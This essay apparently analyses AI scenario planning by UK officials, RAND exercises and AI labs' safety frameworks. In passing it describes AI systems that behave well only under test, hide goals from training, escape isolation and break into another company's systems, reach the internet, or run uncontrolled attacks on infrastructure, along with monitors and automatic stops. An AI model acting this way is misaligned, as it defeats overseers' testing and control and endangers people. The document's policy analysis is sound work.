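Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge came closest to what happened. In that scenario, a few large companies race one another, a breakthrough in 2025 ends worries about the limits of scaling, and towards 2030 one company launches a system it calls AGI, which can work on a single task for days or weeks. The planners imagined that the breakthrough would be a new architecture. It was actually a new way of training models to work through a problem before answering, but it had a similar effect. The capabilities also came earlier than in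 the scenario. By February 2026, according to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites, AI could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, and there were early signs that it could manage some that take weeks.

The "Wild West" scenario was right about one of its turning points, in which authoritarian states begin to sell cheap and capable AI abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors had spent, and China went on to lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

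Other turning points did not happen. Unpredictable Advanced AI depended on a conflict cutting off the supply of advanced chips. AI Disrupts the Workforce depended on a shortage of data centres pushing developers from general systems towards specialised ones. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and general chatbots turned into agents. In the Knife's Edge scenario, public opinion swung in favour of AI after a medical breakthrough, but in 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

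The experts had told GO-Science that high capability went most naturally with controlled access, weaker safety and poor international cooperation. The most serious omission was that none of the five scenarios combined all four. Powerful AI had a safety score of 4 or 5 in the scenarios where it was closed, and was unsafe only where it was open to everyone. The combination must have dropped out at the consistency check or in the vote. The Knife's Edge scenario describes more risk than its score suggests, since its evaluators cannot tell whether the system behaves well only because it detects that they are testing it. But an official who relied on the scores would have concluded that the danger came from open models.

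The scenarios also left little room for rapid progress. Their planners treated superintelligence, AI that exceeds all humans at every mental task, as a "wildcard", which they defined as possible but not likely by 2030. They had some reason for caution, since the experts the UK government consulted in 2023 gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never come. The government's paper also warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. The warning was fair, but it gave readers a reason to discount the people whose expectations held up best. When Todd scored more recent forecasts, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else too cautious.

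### The 2026 set

The planners kept the five uncertainties for the new set and added job losses, which they had previously counted as part of use. They rewrote every scenario, though four of the five have a clear predecessor in the earlier set.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
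| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

The scores are relative to what people expected in 2026, so they can't be compared directly with the older ones. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is much better than 2026's.

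Take-Off supplies the missing combination. From 2029 the leading AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task, and a partnership between the American government and leading American companies controls access to it. The system developed its own goals in training and hides them. The plot resembles *AI 2027*, including a leaked memo whose warning people dismiss because of a race with China. The planners had called this future unlikely in 2023, but now included it among their five scenarios. They created it by merging two of the old scenarios and lowering the Knife's Edge safety score from 4 to 1.

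The merger also removed the combination of the highest capability and low use found in Unpredictable Advanced AI. In the new set, every scenario with highly capable AI has adoption at 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume capability drives adoption, and that adoption could lag if laws, costs or public distrust get in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* describes roughly that future, so the best-known alternative to a take-off has no scenario of its own. That alternative also best matches the planners' own evidence about Britain in 2026, when only about one firm in four used AI and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did.

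Events have already cast doubt on both ends of the range. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce novel insights. It beats experts where answers are easy to check, which the planners' glossary says includes parts of mathematics, but stalls at open-ended work. The planners list mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only in the two middle scenarios. Three months after they published the set, OpenAI released its system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of novel insights. At the other end, Take-Off begins in 2029, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that AI this capable could well arrive before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. A department that tested its plans only against the official set would not have tested them against such an early arrival.

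Like the British planners, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and used a consistency analysis to build the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. They worked on the scenarios from August 2024, revised them as the news changed, set a cut-off date of April 2025 and published in July. GO-Science released its full 2023 set that same April. It presented superintelligence as an unlikely shock, while the Centre presented an intelligence explosion as a main scenario, largely because the British text was already 15 months old.

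### Likelihoods by another route

The British planners gave no likelihoods for either set of scenarios. The strongest reason is that the 2023 experts' dates for AGI ranged from 2025 to "never". An average would have looked precise without describing anyone's view, and officials would probably have planned for whichever scenario had the highest likelihood.

But the scenarios still involved judgements of likelihood. Nineteen of 32 combinations were removed as implausible, without a stated cut-off, and superintelligence was judged unlikely by 2030. The 2026 report includes a key finding that the market for the most advanced AI will probably remain highly concentrated, although in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. An official who reads the findings first is in effect told to take that scenario less seriously.

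Departments also judge for themselves how likely the scenarios are. The health department adapted the 2026 scenarios for a study of health and social care, which the report presents as a model for others. The department assumed high AI capability, using the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and leaving out the two slow ones. It reasoned that the strategic question for the health service is how Britain deploys advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist.

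That reasoning is defensible as a forecast, and the scenarios the department kept are the hardest to cope with, but a slow future can hurt a health service too. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare. If the department had trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans, hospitals would be short of them for years, since doctors take so long to train. The department could have given a slowdown a probability, such as 5%, that others could dispute. Leaving the slow scenarios out affects its plans much as a probability of zero would.

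### Leaving out British policy

Both sets leave out anything the British government might do between now and 2030, because officials can't test a proposed law against a future that already contains a similar one. Most of the experts involved in the first set thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the planners excluded any largely favourable scenario. When the research company Thinks showed the five scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. This is weak evidence about public attitudes, because the planners had written the scenarios to contain problems.

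The planners of 2026 wanted a better balance of scenarios and added Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms, unemployment stays stable and AI is mostly secure. But the rule against writing government policy into the scenarios is hard to keep in a favourable future. In Augmented Growth, Britain and its allies, including the other Five Eyes countries, have agreed on international safety standards, and AI has transformed public services, which the British government largely runs. The scenario is therefore a poor test of whether Britain should push for such standards, because Britain has already agreed to them.

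GO-Science wrote in the first report that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Leaving policy out of the scenarios is still the better choice for testing a single measure. But readers may mistake "what happens if Britain does nothing" for "what will happen", much as British pandemic planners came to treat the spread of influenza as unstoppable after working from figures that left out every countermeasure. GO-Science tries to prevent this by recommending a second exercise, backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

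### A shared baseline

In the foreword to the 2026 set, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says it is intended to be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government, to make long-term planning more consistent. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops.

There are good arguments for giving departments a shared baseline of scenarios. If the education department expects most office jobs to survive and the Treasury expects them to vanish, their plans will clash, and neither may notice until they have committed the money. Few policy teams have the time or expertise to write their own AI scenarios, so the official set can widen the range of futures they consider. A team that has never considered a take-off, for example, will find a careful account of one there.

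Across the whole government, the effect could be the reverse. If 13 departments each wrote their own scenarios, some would probably include AI that is highly capable but little used, or a take-off in 2027. Departments that all start from the same five scenarios will miss the same things, though five is much safer than the single influenza scenario on which Britain based its pandemic planning. The planners encourage teams to develop their own versions for their subjects. The health department did so, and its interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI companies sharpened them. But it stayed within the official framework and ended with fewer scenarios than it started with.

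GO-Science has not published a comparison of what officials expected before and after reading the baseline, so it is unclear whether the baseline widens or standardises their thinking. As evidence of influence, GO-Science says that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely, that it is in regular demand, and that policymakers have tested policies against it. This shows that the scenarios reached people who make decisions, but not that they changed any decision. The health department's case study, the most detailed account of use in the 2026 report, describes improvements to the scenarios but does not mention any change in policy.

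The first set of scenarios produced a short list of "low regret" actions: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it, and working more closely with other countries. These are sensible, but a government could have arrived at them without scenarios. When scenarios are broad enough for every department to use, the actions that suit all of them tend to be broad too.

### A simulated meeting after an AI attack

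*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercise series, in which participants make decisions as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

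Their report covers four sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, that all used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants must advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

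The four groups had 50 participants. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries and serving staff from the defence, state, Treasury and commerce departments. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In every group, the discussion of what to do turned on who had done it:

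| If the attacker was | Participants wanted to | Which made China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable partner |
| An uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly, everywhere | A necessary partner |

These responses are incompatible. A president who mobilised against China in the first turn would badly need its help in the second. Participants therefore wanted a way to trace an AI attack quickly. They also settled on measures that, like the port town's purchase of land, made sense in every case they could think of, whoever was behind the attack. These were strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

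All four groups also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it, since private companies own most of them and many come from abroad. All four thought the United States should set up a private channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis. All four wanted to counterattack in the second turn but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

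Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Although runaway AI caused the imagined disaster, at least some people in every group wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

### What the exercise can reveal about beliefs

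The agreement between groups is useful evidence. Eleven officials and a group of mostly junior analysts have different experience, so a request they both made probably doesn't just reflect one profession's habits. But the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Every group heard the same briefing and discussed options that the exercise designers had written and presented as the work of the participants' staffs. RAND had invited many participants because they already worked on AI or were interested in it, and its analysts picked out the key issues from their notes.

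The sessions cannot show whether anyone came to find an uncontrolled AI more credible. In the second turn the participants are told that one exists in the story, and a player can respond well to that premise without believing that it could ever happen. RAND could have measured belief in the first turn, when the culprit was still unknown, by asking each participant privately how likely it was to be China, terrorists or an AI. It could then have asked again about the real world at the end. Smith and colleagues give no such figures. The researchers who ran the American transport workshops asked the same questions before and after, so they could say how many experts had changed their minds.

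Spending two hours on one vivid scenario could also make participants think it more likely than it is. Tetlock's experts gave higher probabilities to futures they had just imagined in detail. A senior official who attends a RAND session might overestimate the risk of rogue agents as easily as one who skips it might underestimate it. RAND has written other crises for the series, which should help if the same people play more than one.

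The exercise is also built around an expected future. Its designers think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop in response to crises than mainly through policies made in advance. The exercise therefore starts after the attack and mostly produces a list of things to have ready. Participants went on to discuss what could have prevented the attack in only some sessions. If the designers are right, officials need such a list most. But a government that prepared only in this way would get little practice at deciding whether to let the dangerous system be built.

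RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with the missing tools supplied, such as a quick way to trace the attack. This would test the participants' advice. If groups that know the attacker in the first turn still argue over the same choices, tracing matters less than all four groups believed. RAND would need several groups with the tool and several without, drawn from the same mix of people. Otherwise, a difference between a group of officials with the tool and a group of junior analysts without it could come from the people instead of the tool.

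## What AI laboratories and governments could do differently

RAND gave its players a crisis that someone else had written, whereas AI companies and governments choose which futures to plan for. Their published plans differ in how many futures they consider, whether they set triggers for action, and who may act on those triggers.

### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early example of a laboratory planning for more than one future. The company thought that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. It described three scenarios, based on how hard it would be to make such AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing techniques were already largely good enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe was possible, but a great deal of research could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody could make very powerful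 AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn everyone else.

Each case called for different work, so the company spread its research across all three. It assigned them no probabilities and did not say what evidence would show which one was real, though it hoped such evidence would eventually emerge. In a small prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which case the company will have declared true by 2030. They put 56% on the intermediate case and 29% on no declaration.

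All three cases assumed rapid progress, though Anthropic admitted there were good reasons to doubt it. Leaving out a slow case was reasonable in a research plan, because safety research loses little if powerful AI arrives late, but the same omission would be a serious gap in a budget.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specific capabilities. In May 2025 it applied a stricter level of safeguards to a model for the first time, as a precaution. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that pausing while rivals continued could leave the world less safe.

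### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind took a different approach in its April 2025 paper on AGI safety. It described one expected future and listed the assumptions behind it:

- AI will keep improving through roughly the current methods.
- Its abilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI may speed up its own development.
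- Capability will not make large sudden jumps unless computing power or research effort does too.

This is the first step of RAND's assumption-based planning. The last assumption matters most, because the company plans to test its safeguards on each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and a sudden jump in capability would leave no time for that. A useful signpost would be a model that scores far above the trend without a matching increase in computing power.

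Google DeepMind keeps its triggers in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version sets "alert thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and has the company's own governance bodies review the response when a model reaches a threshold.

### OpenAI's triggers in 2026

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "embracing uncertainty" among the company's principles, meaning that it learns from each release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a model through research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before entering each new stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The stages all fall within one expected future, in which models keep getting stronger and the company keeps releasing them.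 Within that future, OpenAI plans for the failure of any one safeguard by having others behind it.

The triggers are more precise than those of most scenario exercises. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and alerts security staff, but people make the larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

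OpenAI had to use these rules, or improvise beyond them, several times in 2026:

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models in a security test escaped isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company | Stricter rules for training, testing and release |
| August | Early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cyberattack skills | Announced a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
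| 1 September | OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical | Stronger safeguards; Astra was on sale by 11 September |
| 20 September | An agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

The Critical threshold was a real trigger, because OpenAI had written down the event and its consequence in April 2025, long before a model reached it. It is harder to say how much the rule mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for changing pace, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm might have paused without any rule. OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The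 pause was also limited to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for models that the company intended to release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

The September escape shows that delays can arise after monitors notice a problem. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone must still give the order, so the automatic stop is the more important change. It works because nobody needs to debate whether a model has reached the internet. No sensor can determine whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough, because that requires judgement.

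During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggested a way around this difficulty. Companies would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An ordinary trigger lets work continue until someone proves there is a problem, but this rule would stop it until someone makes the case for continuing. Any delay would then leave training paused, which is safer.

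### An American strategy

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", contains more than 90 actions for federal agencies. They include faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. The plan is based on one expected future, in which countries compete for dominance in AI and the United States must win.

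The American plan sets no level of AI capability or damage at which the policy would change. The president could change it at any time, but no official is responsible for saying when it should change. The plan calls for scenario planning only at a Department of Labor research hub that would study AI's effect on jobs, where the plan's writers were evidently less sure of the outcome. The British government has five official AI scenarios for departments to test their plans against.

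### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, who reviewed AGI forecasting, made three recommendations in April 2026, mainly to the American government. They want planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies could likewise add an early arrival of AGI to their contingencies. They also want planners to choose futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, because people tend to anchor on comfortable ones.

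They also want clear triggers for reassessing a plan. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine a plan that assumes AGI is far off. The software example also shows how fast a trigger can go out of date. By February 2026, two months before RAND published it, there were early signs that AI could manage some tasks that take people weeks. An agency that adopted the trigger would have had to decide almost at once whether "some" was enough, so a good trigger needs to specify a success rate as well as a task length.

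Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should take effect when a laboratory demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until displacement shows up in wages and employment, but governments must pass the laws and build the retraining programmes years earlier.

The last of the three recommendations is to ask conditional questions. An official deciding what to do learns little from knowing that an event has a 20% chance. It is more useful to know how that chance would change if, for example, the government restricted chip exports or reached an agreement with China. RAND's reviewers doubt that agencies will start asking such questions unless senior officials make them.

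The same reviewers warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and other supposedly difficult tests, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The reviewers conclude that an indicator should start a discussion, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and people will dispute what each one means. That is sensible for large decisions, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. British officials held a discussion after their coronavirus exercise but never assigned its 12 actions to anyone.

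Laboratories and governments could decide which responses to automate by how much harm a false alarm would do. A machine can stop a single training job, because a mistake wastes some computing time. Halting a whole programme is disruptive enough to need a human decision, but the plan can still specify who must decide, by when, and what happens if they miss the deadline.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A laboratory must choose among three plans without knowing whether AI progress will slow, continue at its present pace or take off. Each number is a score from 0 to 10 for how well a plan turns out.

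| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the expected future | 8 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Built for take-off | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Staged, with triggers | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The first plan's regret is 8 because it scores 1 in a take-off, where the best plan scores 9. The staged plan is never the best, but it is always within 2 points of the best. A laboratory that wants to keep its largest regret small will choose the staged plan.

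A laboratory that wants the highest average result needs probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of slowing at 10% and the chance of take-off at *p*, which leaves 0.9 − *p* for present trends. The plan for the expected future then averages 0.1 × 8 + (0.9 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 1, or 9.8 − 9*p*. The staged plan averages 7.8 − *p*, which is higher only when *p* is above 25%. The chance of slowing doesn't affect this comparison, because the staged plan scores 2 points lower whether progress slows or continues. When *p* is above 52.5%, the plan built for take-off has the highest average of the three.

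Suppose the laboratory's leaders put take-off at 15% and spend a day inside a vivid take-off scenario. If they still say 15% and still choose by averages, they will keep the plan for the expected future, which wins by 8.45 points to 7.65. To change their choice among these plans, the scenario would have to move their estimate past 25% or change their decision rule, for example by persuading them to choose by regret. The exercise could also give them a plan they had not thought of, but that plan would still have to win under the same beliefs and rule.

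The staged plan also depends on people acting on its triggers. If the signs of a take-off appear and nobody moves to the next stage, the plan may score 1 in that scenario, like the first plan. Its scores would then be 6, 8 and 1, which are never better than the first plan's and usually worse.

### Competition, investors and speed

Competition makes staging less attractive. Suppose rivals race ahead while the laboratory builds in stages, which lowers the staged plan's score from 8 to 7 if progress continues and leaves the other scores unchanged. The staged plan then has the highest average only if the chance of take-off is between about 32% and 40%. Below that range the plan for the expected future does better, and above it the plan for take-off does. A laboratory that thinks the chance is 30% would build in stages if its rivals did the same, and would race if they did not.

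Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement may be difficult. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

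These triggers have no thresholds and no one to enforce them. The choice of measure is also a risk, because a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what people care about. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020 the best model they cite scored about 43%, against about 90% for experts. By 2023 the leading score was 86%, and soon the test barely distinguished the best models from one another. Perplexity is harder to saturate, but using it as a limit still makes sense only if it tracks what models can do.

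In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked governments for common standards on when companies should slow or stop. Only a government can make a company's rivals follow such standards, so governments are the right ones to ask.

A company that has raised money from investors by describing rapid growth has a reason not to publish a scenario in which growth stalls. This kind of pressure can become strong, as it did in the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of chips became the industry's roadmap, and Moore later said everyone understood that they would fall behind if they didn't keep to that pace. Yet the companies that have spent heavily in expectation of rapid growth have the most need to consider a slow scenario. If unpaid bills for data centres cut the first plan's score from 8 to 2 when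 progress slows, the staged plan becomes the better choice once the chance of take-off passes 17.5%. A board can ask for that calculation in private.

Scenario planning is also slow. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that a workshop typically produces three to five stories, and nobody can hold a new workshop each time the news changes. They built a program that works out every outcome a set of events can lead to within a fixed number of steps. For six countries as they stood at the start of 2021, and up to five events, it found that five of the 15 possible pairs could go to war. All three wars that broke out between those countries by 2026 were among the five. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time, but the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had begun. In a similar test on shipping, the program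 found the Suez Canal blockage of 2021 but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

A program like this can rerun scenarios overnight, but it cannot make ministers attend a meeting. Faster updates would help with AI, where official British scenarios were 15 months old when the full set first became public. RAND's reviewers recommend tracking many constantly updated indicators, more as a trading firm does than as in an annual report. Combined with triggers, this would let officials check a few scenarios often without rewriting them.

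### Scenarios as advocacy

People who write AI scenarios have their own aims. Shell's planners gave governments advice that suited Shell, and the AI Futures Project published its dates partly to argue for a pause. Lehane's essay describes a closing window in which "the greater risk now is waiting too long". It recommends strict rules for the few companies at the frontier, including OpenAI, and light regulation for everyone else. Those rules may be right, but the essay does not consider a future in which they prove mistaken, for example because progress slows and the rules mostly protect the companies large enough to comply. RAND's reviewers list that among the dangers of regulating too early.

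Officials can test any set of scenarios by checking whether it includes at least one future in which its writer's favourite policy does badly. Advocates rarely include one, which gives governments a reason to pay for independent scenarios and forecasts. RAND's reviewers also want independent tests, and note that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and answers. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a score.

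### The case for a single forecast

The worked example can also support the opposite conclusion. The choice depends on whether the chance of take-off is above or below 25%, which is a question for forecasters. If better forecasting showed that the chance was 3%, the laboratory should drop the staged plan and its triggers and commit to the expected future. If the chance was 70%, the laboratory should build for take-off. On this view, governments would do more good by spending their workshop money on forecasting tournaments and better measurements.

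How much a better forecast helps depends on the plan an organisation already has. Someone who knew the future could always pick the best plan, but the staged plan is never more than 2 points behind it, so a laboratory that has already staged its plans would gain at most 2 points from even a perfect forecast. A laboratory that has committed to the expected future and is about to meet a take-off could gain 8 points from the same forecast. Forecasting and robust planning are partial substitutes, so an organisation that trusts its forecasts less should spend more on robust planning.

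There is little reason to rely heavily on long-range AI forecasts. RAND's reviewers cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. The reviewers also know of no evidence on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Shorter-range forecasts are more useful, and they are the kind a trigger needs.

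The argument for committing to one plan is stronger. Some projects only work if people believe in them for years, and a government wastes much of its money if it starts and stops funding research or training engineers as forecasts change. Moore's law was useful as a shared forecast because chipmakers, their suppliers and governments could plan around it. Preparing for an unlikely AI take-off also takes money and staff from current problems, and RAND's reviewers point out that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of caution.

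Governments can sort AI policies by whether their value depends on when AGI arrives. Research, training and the ability to test AI systems are worth steady funding in every case, so a government can commit to them without agreeing on a date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, and delaying worker retraining makes sense mainly if it is not. These policies need triggers, which are agreed signals for when to act. But if the most alarming forecasts are right, many of the preparations on RAND's list will not be ready in time. A government that accepts even a modest chance of this has to start with the measures it can finish within months.
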